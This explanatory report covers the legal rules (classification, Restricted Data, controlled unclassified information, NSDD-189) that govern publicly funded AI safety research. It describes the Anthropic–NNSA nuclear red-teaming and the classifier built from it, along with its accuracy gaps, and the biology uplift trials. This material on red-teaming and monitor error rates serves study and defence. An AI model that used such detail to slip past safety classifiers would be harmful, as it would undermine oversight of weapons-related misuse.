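# Classified, security-restricted and publication-mandated AI safety research under public funding

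## What makes publicly funded AI safety research secret, restricted or public

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm, either by failing or by helping people who mean harm, and how to prevent it. Much of it consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Companies, charitable foundations and governments pay for this research. Government funding can come with access to secret data and secure buildings that no private donor can offer. It can also come with rules about who may take part, where they may work, and what they may or must publish.

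Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a subject that makes AI safety research secret. A company that sells a chatbot wants to know how much uplift the model gives, meaning how much it improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. For nuclear weapons, measuring this requires checking the chatbot's answers about bomb design against real designs, which US law keeps secret. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes such evaluation as "challenging for a private company acting alone". In April 2024 it began working on the problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff "red-teamed" Claude, meaning they tried to make it reveal dangerous information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke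 info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in a top secret environment.

Rules can apply to the information a publicly funded AI safety project uses or creates, the people who work on it, the place where they work, and the output they want to release. Meeting one rule does not satisfy the others. A scientist cleared to see secret data still cannot open it in an ordinary office, and a result that contains no secrets may still need a sponsor's approval before it goes to a journal.

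### The information

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people with a clearance and a need to know. Most US secrets of this kind get their status from an executive order, which is a president's instruction to federal agencies. The text is in the Obama White House's *Classified National Security Information*, or Executive Order 13526 of December 2009, and federal regulations still cited it in August 2026. The order has three levels, which depend on the harm that officials expect from an unauthorized disclosure:

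- Top Secret: "exceptionally grave damage" to national security
- Secret: serious damage
- Confidential: damage

The subjects that can be classified include weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, so an agency's evaluation of how well a model breaks into military networks could qualify. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority can make the original decision to classify, and only for information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. They must set an end date, normally within 25 years, with exceptions for human intelligence sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. They may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security, or use classification to hide an error or avoid embarrassment.

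Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the combination reveals something that meets the standard for classification, which could matter a good deal for AI work. For example, a list of the test questions on which a model gave correct and dangerous answers might be harmful even if each question came from a public textbook and was harmless on its own.

Restricted Data is a separate category with its own statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Federal regulations define it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has declassified or removed from the category. The regulations presume that new information fitting this definition is classified, without any official having to act,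 until the Energy Department's Director of the Office of Classification rules on it. Restricted Data has the same three level names as other classified information, but it never declassifies automatically over time.

It also applies much more broadly than the executive order. The regulation covers any person who generates information that could be Restricted Data, and "person" includes companies, universities and private individuals. If a safety researcher with no clearance and no government money gets a chatbot to produce a workable weapon design, that text could, under the regulation's wording, be Restricted Data as soon as it is generated.

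Controlled unclassified information (CUI) ranks below both of these. It is government information that is not classified but that agencies may share only under set rules. Under the eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, agencies can impose these controls only where a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy requires or permits them. The DOE's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* gives examples that include export-controlled information, certain unclassified nuclear information and personal data. In AI safety, a contractor's report to an agency on unpatched flaws that a model found in a federal computer system could be CUI. CUI excludes information that a private body keeps in its own systems and that neither came from the government nor was created for it, such as a company's record of its own red-teaming.

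### The person

A security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information. Under the Obama White House order, an agency head or a designee makes that decision, and the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information. For example, a cleared chemist at a government laboratory cannot read the results of a nuclear red-teaming exercise unless her work requires it.

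This can shut out the developers of the model being tested. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, it directs several agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models cross the threshold. Companies that take part will presumably learn how their models score, but Hickok (2026) warned in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that their developers may not if they lack security clearance.

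Access also depends on nationality. US agencies ordinarily give clearances only to citizens. Even in unclassified work, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that colleague's country. US agencies may, however, share classified information with foreign governments under conditions set by the executive order.

### The place

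An accredited facility is a building, room or computer system that a government authority has approved for classified work. According to the section headings on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations, the Energy Department's rules on such facilities for Restricted Data include sections on storage, transmission, destruction, inspections, the use of computers and mobile devices, and the suspension or revocation of a facility's approval.

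AI evaluation is hard to fit into such a system because the model being tested normally runs on a company's commercial servers. A tester who types secret information into a public chatbot sends it to a machine that isn't approved to hold it. Tests involving secrets therefore require running a copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that together with the architecture make up a working model, on approved machines. Axios reported that Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services for the NNSA pilot.

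Controlled unclassified information (CUI) needs much less physical protection than classified information. For CUI, a "controlled environment" is any space that an authorized holder considers to have adequate physical or procedural controls, such as barriers or managed entry. A university laboratory with a good lock and a list of people allowed in might be adequate for paper records.

Several kinds of institution can offer accredited space. The Energy Department's national laboratories are the best known. Most are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are privately run and work for a government sponsor under a long-term agreement. Some universities run a university-affiliated research center (UARC), which has a similar long-term relationship with a defense or other federal sponsor. An ordinary campus department usually has no accredited space.

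The US government's own AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does mainly unclassified work. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. Its mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons, and to coordinate with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies. An executive order of late September 2026 told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* explained, and the office is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Most of its published work carries the older name.

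The boundary is not strict, though. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the unit's new agreements with three developers. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, notes that the agreements support testing in classified environments and that the developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

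### The output

A project's results may be subject to rules that restrict their release, require it, or both. Publication review gives a sponsor or security office the right to read a paper before release and sometimes to stop it. An open-access mandate requires publications, and often data, from a funder's grants to be free to the public. A government-funded study of why language models deceive their users might be subject only to an open-access mandate. Such work is normally fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, leaves fundamental research largely unrestricted unless an agency classifies it.

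Restricted Data brings the strictest review. Anyone with access to it must send material that might contain it to an authorized reviewer before public release. Under the eCFR, they also may not confirm or expand on the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, on the ground that a comment would reveal which passages are right. So if an outside researcher publishes a chatbot's answer about bomb design, the people best able to judge the answer cannot discuss it in public.

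Secret work can still produce something that outsiders can use. The executive order directs officials to put classified material in a separate addendum where practicable, so that the rest of a document can be shared. NNSA, working with Anthropic, drew up a list after a year of red-teaming of signs that separate a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy or medicine. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. NNSA then tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts, so Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' data. Anthropic could publish the results of that preliminary test, in which the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the others. The classifier later wrongly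 flagged some real conversations when news from the Middle East prompted users to ask about nuclear weapons.

Two further terms describe outputs that may be risky without being secret. Dual-use research or technology has both civilian and military uses or, in biology, both beneficial and harmful ones. The same physics underlies reactors and bombs, and a model that helps design vaccines may also help with pathogens. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. For example, publishing a sentence that reliably switches off a model's refusals would help attackers as well as warn developers. Neither label makes a result classified, so where no other rule applies, researchers have to decide for themselves whether to publish.

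### Who decides

Several institutions decide whether publicly funded AI safety research is restricted or public. For example, a university team with a federal grant might want to test whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The funding agency writes the terms of the award, which may include open access, publication review or controls on controlled unclassified information (CUI). The CUI regulation does not bind universities directly, so those controls reach the team only through the award agreement. The university decides whether to accept the terms, and some universities refuse any award that restricts publication or participation. If the team wants to share controlled technology with a foreign member, the export-control office decides whether it needs a license. For most dual-use items, that office is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

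The team may also come across something it thinks should be secret. Grantees cannot classify it themselves, but under the Obama White House order they must protect the information, send it promptly to the agency with the relevant expertise and authority, and wait up to 30 days for an answer. The same duty applies to agency employees, contractors and licensees. The order places no equivalent duty on privately funded researchers.

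Different rules apply to nuclear information, which can be Restricted Data even if someone in the United States generates it privately and without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make that determination for privately generated information, and the eCFR text requires them to do so in writing and forbids them to delegate the decision. Less senior officials can make the determination for government research.

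Authority over AI evaluations is still changing. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, after coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

### Why foundation money rarely meets the same rules

A foundation can pay for salaries, computers and conferences, but it cannot give a grantee access to classified information, because only a government agency can authorize that and the foundation has no classified data of its own. It can set its own publication terms, such as immediate open access or a private agreement to withhold dangerous findings. However, it can enforce those terms only through the contract and the threat of refusing further grants, whereas unauthorized disclosure of classified information can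 be a crime.

| Rule | US government grant or contract | Foundation grant |
|---|---|---|
| Classification by executive order | Possible for work produced for the government | Generally absent, unless the project uses government information |
| Restricted Data | Applies | Applies |
| Controlled unclassified information | Applies where the agreement includes it | Does not cover the project's own independent data |
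| Security clearance | The agency can arrange one if the work needs it | The foundation cannot grant one |
| Export controls | Apply, with broad exclusions for published and fundamental research | Apply, with the same exclusions |
| Publication terms | Set by the agency and by law | Set by the foundation |

Privately funded researchers might overlook the second and fifth rows, but a charity's grantee who generates weapon-design data or sends controlled technology abroad has the same legal problem as a federal contractor.

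Access to government information can bring secrecy whoever pays for the research. Anthropic is a private company and was testing its own product, but NNSA still limited what it could see in its nuclear work. Much public funding, on the other hand, doesn't bring secrecy. A federal grant for an unclassified study of model behavior may leave its holder about as free as a foundation grant would, apart from the paperwork and the duty to publish.

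People who accept this legal picture still disagree about how to use it. They commonly take four positions, some of which can be held together. Some want the government to test the most dangerous capabilities inside its own secure facilities, where the real data are. Others think publicly funded research should be public by default so that outsiders can check it. Others favor limits on foreign participation in sensitive projects as part of research security, the rules meant to keep foreign governments from improperly obtaining or influencing research. Still others think researchers should withhold hazardous results even when no law classifies them. Much of the disagreement depends on practical questions: how much the national laboratories contribute to AI safety, whether enough AI researchers can get clearances, which institutions can host the work when many universities refuse secret research,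 how far export controls apply to ordinary collaboration, how the European Union screens dual-use projects for security, and whether outsiders should trust an evaluation whose methods and results stay secret.

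## The case for testing nuclear and biological risks inside government

The case for testing inside government starts with the need for graders who know the right answers. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about bomb design. A physicist without a clearance can check whether the answer fits textbook physics, but she cannot check it against the secret designs that worked. She therefore cannot reliably tell whether it is expert-sounding nonsense or a close reconstruction of something the weapons laboratories have protected for decades. The developer may then block harmless questions about reactors because she overrated the danger, or release a model that helps someone build a weapon because she underrated it.

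Quist's *Security Classification of Information* recounts that during the Second World War, American physicists measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that graphite would work very well in a reactor. They chose not to publish. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Someone who saw both results in 1941 would have had to repeat the experiment to know which to trust. A chatbot that picked the correct figure out of conflicting public ones would be giving real help, and an evaluator who didn't have the correct figure would not notice.

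There is also a legal argument for testing inside government. Suppose an outside group writes a nuclear test with an answer key. If the key contains only what is in the open literature, the test measures how well a model recalls public facts. A key that is correct on points the literature omits or gets wrong is probably Restricted Data, whoever wrote it, so sharing a more useful test carries a greater legal risk. Marked transcripts raise the same problem, since marking a chatbot's answer correct confirms the information in it.

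A private group cannot easily know in advance whether its work is secret, because the work could be secret from the start, before the Energy Department's leaders have ruled on it. When they rule that private work is Restricted Data, *§ 1045.90* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the department to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, though the notice need not reveal any details.

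NNSA's staff don't have these problems because they know the designs, hold the clearances and work on approved machines. Marina Favaro, who led national security policy at Anthropic, told Axios in 2024 that the federal government had "unique expertise" for evaluating certain national security risks, even though industry led in building the models.

### How the Atomic Energy Act worked in the *Progressive* case

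The government has gone to court over bomb information that a private citizen compiled. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. He had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, and he said all his sources were unclassified. An editor sent the draft to the department for a check of its technical accuracy. Two officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. The department offered to help rewrite those passages, but the magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

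The government relied on two sections of the Act. One forbids anyone to communicate Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. The other lets the government ask a court to stop a violation before it happens. The government did not have to show that Morland had stolen a document or broken a promise of secrecy.

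The magazine argued that a diligent reader could find everything in the draft article in public sources. The government replied that some of it had never appeared in print, and that even public facts could be dangerous when combined. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist who had written about the hydrogen bomb, swore that the public literature did not contain the design concepts in the draft.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the trial judge sided with the government and barred the magazine from publishing Morland's article. Warren (1979) found that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that were not public. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb requires a large and sophisticated industry, but he thought it could save a medium-sized nation time by helping it avoid "blind alleys". He also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to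 separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones. He reasoned that wrongly barring publication would seriously harm press freedom, but wrongly allowing it could lead to a nuclear war, which a later ruling could not undo.

This reasoning also applies to language models, since much of what they do is find and combine scattered public facts. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that outputs bomb instructions could well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public sources. They think the weights of an openly released model might themselves be secret from the start if users can retrieve such information from them. They also suggest that courts could treat a developer's published warnings about nuclear risk as evidence that it had "reason to believe" its model could cause harm. If they are right, a company that investigates the risk and reports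 its concerns increases its own legal exposure, which gives it another reason to want an agency to run the tests.

The statute looks weaker in light of how the case ended. According to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to point out published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. A newspaper then published another letter, from a private citizen named Charles Hansen, that disclosed the secret. The government gave up. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the dismissal on October 1, and the magazine ran the article in November, about half a year later than it would have without the injunction. The appeals court therefore never decided whether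 the government can constitutionally suppress nuclear information that a private person has worked out alone.

### What Anthropic and NNSA did

Anthropic's work with NNSA is the best-documented example of testing AI models for nuclear risks inside government. NNSA first tested Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment. The pilot ran until February 2025, which gave NNSA time to also test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

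NNSA's experts then probed the models for about a year. This stage most needed secret knowledge, and the public knows least about it. Axios reported in November 2024 that Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the testing was so sensitive. Outsiders do not know whether either model gave useful help with a weapon.

NNSA then wrote Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company could use without knowing the reasons behind them. For example, NNSA might say that questions about a certain metal are worrying when they concern conditions that no reactor produces. An engineer could program a filter to look for such questions without learning what a bomb designer would do with the answers.

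NNSA also supplied example prompts for testing the classifier that Anthropic built from the list, and Anthropic generated more from them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

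Overall, the classifier labeled 96.2 percent of the prompts correctly. It detected 94.8 percent of harmful conversations and passed the other 5.2 percent as benign, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*. Axios also wrote that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If any prompts were used for both, the scores would overstate the classifier's accuracy.

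Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of real Claude conversations. Members of Anthropic's red team, unaware that it was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying nuclear prompts, and the classifier flagged them. It also flagged innocent conversations about the Middle East, but a second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them. Anthropic concluded that the classifier performed well but gave no counts of correct flags, false alarms or misses in real use. Misses are especially hard to count because someone would have to read conversations that the classifier did not flag.

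### What 96 percent accuracy leaves unknown

Every error in the test was a missed harmful prompt. According to the published figures, these misses were 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 percent of all the prompts, so about 73 percent of the prompts must have been harmful. In a set of 300, that is about 220 harmful prompts and only about 80 harmless ones.

Getting 80 harmless prompts right is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the false alarm rate is zero. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none in a sample of 80.

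In real use, harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones, so small differences in the false alarm rate matter a great deal. As a made-up example, suppose ten out of one million conversations are harmful. A classifier that catches 94.8 percent of harmful conversations would typically find nine or ten of them. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag at different false alarm rates, all of which are compatible with a perfect score on 80 harmless prompts.

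| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Number of false alarms | Flags that are truly harmful | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | All | Above 99.99% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | About 1 in 100 | 99.9% |
| 1% | About 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | About 1 in 3,900 | 96.3% |

The classifier in the last row is almost as accurate as the one Anthropic reported, yet its reviewers would have to read thousands of innocent conversations for each harmful one. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.999 percent accurate while missing every harmful conversation. To judge a classifier like this, people need to know its false alarm rate on real conversations, how many harmful conversations it misses, and how much work its flags create for reviewers.

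Real traffic may also be harder to classify than the test prompts. Anthropic said that its synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, while real conversations were "more complex and surprising". NNSA's knowledge made the labels on the test prompts trustworthy, but it couldn't ensure that the prompts resembled what users type.

### Whether biology needs the same treatment

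The argument is weaker for biology, which has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Researchers can also often test the relevant skills with harmless materials. To study whether a chatbot could teach a beginner to grow a dangerous virus, a researcher can ask beginners to grow a safe one. She can measure the results by counting living cells with ordinary laboratory equipment, so she doesn't need secret answers to check them against.

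*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an unclassified trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that model "reverse genetics", which means building a virus from its genetic sequence. One task was to make an adeno-associated virus carrying a gene for a green fluorescent protein. Participants had to work out for themselves which procedures and materials to use.

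The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

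Too few people finished in either group to rule out that AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the actual rate in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures favored the AI group somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the AI users who succeeded did so about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

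Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did not do the tasks as one continuous project. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it provides little direct evidence of how much the models on sale in October 2026 could help a beginner.

The researchers could run the trial and publish it without classified data, which matters for the argument about secrecy. Funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing and approved publication. The board's review was a form of control over hazardous information that did not require an agency with classification powers.

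Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories, has done a similar study with OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (July 2024) reported that people without training in molecular biology would use AI to carry out basic laboratory work. Los Alamos said the tests would use safe substitutes for dangerous tasks and materials and measure how much GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, improved completion and accuracy. OpenAI said the study would include the model's vision and voice features so that it could help people while they worked.

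The study went ahead, and Los Alamos National Laboratory says that nonexperts guided by AI learned to engineer *E. coli* bacteria to make insulin and then purified it. It says the findings show ways AI can raise beginners' skills for both beneficial and malicious uses. The laboratory's own research program funded the study, while OpenAI supplied the models and advice on how they work. The result supports the view that beginners can get practical help from AI. But the laboratory doesn't say how much better they did than similar people without AI, so the result can't be used to check the 1.4-fold estimate from Hong and colleagues.

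Supporters of government testing can reply that exercises such as growing a safe virus or making insulin measure general skill, while a weapon might depend on a few unusual steps that these exercises leave out. A government may hold secret records of which steps stopped earlier weapons programs, and an expert with those records could tell whether a model's advice solves a problem that defeated past attempts. This is a good reason to use classified testing for particular agents and techniques, but a much weaker reason to classify all biological testing, since studies of hands-on skill don't require those records. Researchers must separately decide how to handle dangerous biological protocols that no law classifies.

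### Objections from old physics and scarce material

Critics of nuclear secrecy point out that the basic physics of the bomb is 80 years old. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper using only public information. Zhang and Henderson say the government classified his work. They suggest that if ordinary people can soon use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps put less effort into restricting information and more into later stages, such as controlling the things a bomb-maker would need.

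The usual reply is that old knowledge can be incomplete or unreliable. A student's paper design may contain errors that only a weapons designer would spot, and a model that corrected those errors would be more dangerous than one that repeated the design. In 1979 Warren was also impressed that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb, some 26 years after the first American one, but the count doesn't show how much secrecy contributed, because few countries may have had the industry or the wish to build one.

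A more practical objection is that a bomb-maker needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are much harder to get than information. The Frontier Model Forum's paper on nuclear security, *Research Update* (2026), calls access to high-quality material the main bottleneck for a malicious actor. Experts at the Forum's 2025 workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation said the most severe outcomes would be theft of material that could be used in a bomb and sabotage of a nuclear facility that causes serious harm.

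They also proposed avoiding the problem of secret designs by studying how well facilities and materials are protected. A tester could check whether a model helps a thief piece together a site plan from public documents or write a convincing message to trick an employee. Neither test requires knowing how a bomb works. The Forum says this approach "effectively" avoids the need for highly classified information.

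It may not avoid sensitive information as fully as that suggests. The same paper says that much of the important information about security procedures, weak points at facilities and likely attacks is sensitive or classified, which makes it hard for AI companies to design good tests. It lists designing tests without such information as future work. A company could use an imaginary facility for early experiments, but someone with access to real security plans would need to tell it whether the facility was realistic.

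The two approaches also address different dangers. If the user is a terrorist group with no plutonium, a model that helps with theft is probably more worrying than one that improves a bomb design. Design help could save time for a government that already has nuclear material and engineers, which was the danger Warren described. It therefore makes sense to do most work on theft and sabotage without weapons secrets and to keep a smaller classified program for design questions.

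Testing inside government still depends on the company and the government staying on good terms. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported in March that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The dispute was about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, not the usefulness of the nuclear tests, but it put the arrangement behind them in doubt.

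In June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, for information up to the level of Secret Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). It described the system as the first cloud authorized for such data across the agency. The first project to use it is the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program for using AI in science. Such a system could make it easier to test models against real weapons data if developers supply the models and NNSA assigns people to test them.

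## The case for publishing what public money pays for

When NNSA tests a model in a secret facility, outsiders learn only what the agency and the developer choose to release. Many scientists and open-research advocates want the opposite default, where publicly funded work is published unless someone gives a specific reason to withhold it. Their two arguments lead to different demands. The scientific argument is that open research is more reliable and useful because other people can check, reuse and correct it. The civic argument is that taxpayers should be able to see what they paid for.

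### The scientific argument

How much outsiders can check depends on how much researchers release. The figures Anthropic published for its nuclear classifier, for example, let readers work out what kind of errors it made in the test, but not how often it flags innocent users.

Publishing helps correct errors, which last longer when the people who know better keep quiet. The wartime silence about graphite helped the Americans because the error was their enemy's, but in AI safety the error might well be on one's own side. If a federally funded team doesn't publish its finding that a popular method of detecting deceptive answers fails on newer models, companies may keep relying on that method.

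Reuse is especially valuable in AI safety research because the models under study change every few months. A measurement of one model goes out of date quickly, but another group can run the same test on the next model if it has the prompts, the settings and the rules for grading answers. An article rarely contains all of these, so the scientific argument for publication applies to data and code as well.

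### The civic argument

The fullest official statement of the civic argument in the United States is *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research* (Nelson, 2022), a memorandum to federal agencies by Alondra Nelson, who was then running the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Nelson wrote that there should be "no delay between taxpayers and the returns on their investments in research". A 2013 policy had already made more than 8 million papers free to read, and over 3 million people a day were reading them. But it let publishers keep a paper behind a paywall for its first 12 months, when only people with money or a good library could read it. The *Fact Sheet* from SPARC, an open-access advocacy group, makes the same appeal on behalf of taxpayers.

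The civic argument for publication is stronger when it rests on accountability than when it rests on payment alone. Paying for research gives taxpayers a claim to benefit from it, but they can benefit from secret work, as they do from submarines whose plans they don't expect to see. A government that funds AI safety research may also buy from AI companies and regulate them, and citizens who can't see the research can't judge whether it was worth the money or was too lenient toward a favored company. Nelson also wanted the public to be able to see who did each piece of research, which agency paid for it, and how far other scientists had reviewed it.

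A clear report of the overall results would meet most of taxpayers' demand to see what they paid for. Few of them want 10,000 chatbot transcripts, though another research team might need them.

### Whether openness leads to more research

Nelson's main example was the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments, companies and scientists agreed to share research immediately and, by her account, discovery sped up. The pandemic also brought a lot of money and attention, so we can't tell from this example how much the sharing contributed. Economists have found comparisons in biology that better isolate the effect of sharing.

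*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2016) examines what happened when academics gained easier access to genetically engineered mice. The chemical company DuPont held rights over some of the main engineering techniques and put conditions on academics who wanted to use or share the mice. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) signed agreements with DuPont that made access much easier. The paper compares follow-on work from the affected mice with that from other laboratory mice, before and after the agreements, which removes any trend common to both groups. It finds that the agreements drew in new researchers and led to more varied lines of research. They did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, although critics of weaker property rights might have predicted a drop.

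*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) compares human genes that the company Celera sequenced first, restricting use of the data for up to two years, with genes that were public from the start. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by roughly 20 to 30 percent.

Free articles have a weaker record. Davis (2011), in *Open access, readership, citations*, reported an experiment in which 36 journals made 712 randomly chosen articles free, out of 3,245. Readers downloaded the free articles more, but researchers cited them no more often over the next three years. Most scientists who would cite a paper can probably already get it through a library. The extra readers may have been people outside research, which would support the civic argument but not the scientific one.

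Scientists could already read about DuPont's mice before the agreements, which changed access to the mice themselves. In AI safety, the nearest equivalents to the mice are test code, prompts, datasets and model weights. The evidence therefore supports sharing research tools more than it supports making articles free. It also measures only the amount and variety of follow-on research. A better way to defeat a chatbot's refusals could lead to plenty of further work, some of it by attackers, a problem that hardly arises with laboratory mice.

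### The Corson report

Foreign governments also read freely available research. US officials and scientists had been arguing about this since a 1976 Defense Science Board report, and in 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a study by the National Academy of Sciences. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) is usually called the Corson report after the study's chair, Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University.

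The panel concluded that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities or open scientific communication. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2012) reports that the panel contrasted "security through secrecy" with "security by accomplishment", which means staying ahead by doing better research, and thought the second might have more to offer.

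The panel relied partly on secret intelligence and wrote a classified version of one section for readers with clearances. The National Academies stated that the public report completely reflected the main thrust of the panel's findings, but readers without clearances could not check some of the evidence for openness.

### What NSDD-189 requires

Three years later President Reagan turned the panel's conclusion into policy with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and makes classification the means of controlling it when national security requires control. An agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it makes an award, and must review its awards periodically.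 If it doesn't classify the research, it may not restrict how the researchers do the work or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

Suppose an agency pays a university to study whether language models hide their reasoning, and an official later worries about the results. Under the directive, the official can try to have them classified but can't simply ask the team to keep quiet. Because the executive order limits the classification of basic research, most grant-funded work of this kind should face no secrecy restrictions.

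Scientists were pleased but wary. *Physics Today*'s editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone but noted that only practice would show whether it worked. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* expressed more suspicion and described a loophole in the directive and the accompanying memorandum to Cabinet officers.

The exception for statutes allows many restrictions. The Atomic Energy Act is a statute, so Restricted Data stays secret even when the research is academic. Congress can also add new restrictions, as it did when it moved research satellites out of the Commerce Department's export rules. COGR, an association of research universities, described that change in a 2001 handout. Controlled unclassified information is harder to fit under the exception, because an agency can impose those controls through a regulation or a government-wide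 policy. The directive makes an exception only for statutes, so read literally, it would rule out many such controls on unclassified fundamental research, and a university could cite it when negotiating an award.

### Whether the directive still holds

COGR noted in 2001 that no one had revoked NSDD-189. That November, soon after the September 11 attacks, National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice confirmed in a letter that it remained in effect. The Defense Department has also reaffirmed it in a memorandum to the military departments on contracted research, according to AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

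Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, written for university lawyers, calls the directive "still-current" but under pressure, mainly from concern about technology transfer to China. Export law's own exclusion for fundamental research follows the directive, and the article warns that the government may narrow that exclusion for riskier projects or collaborators.

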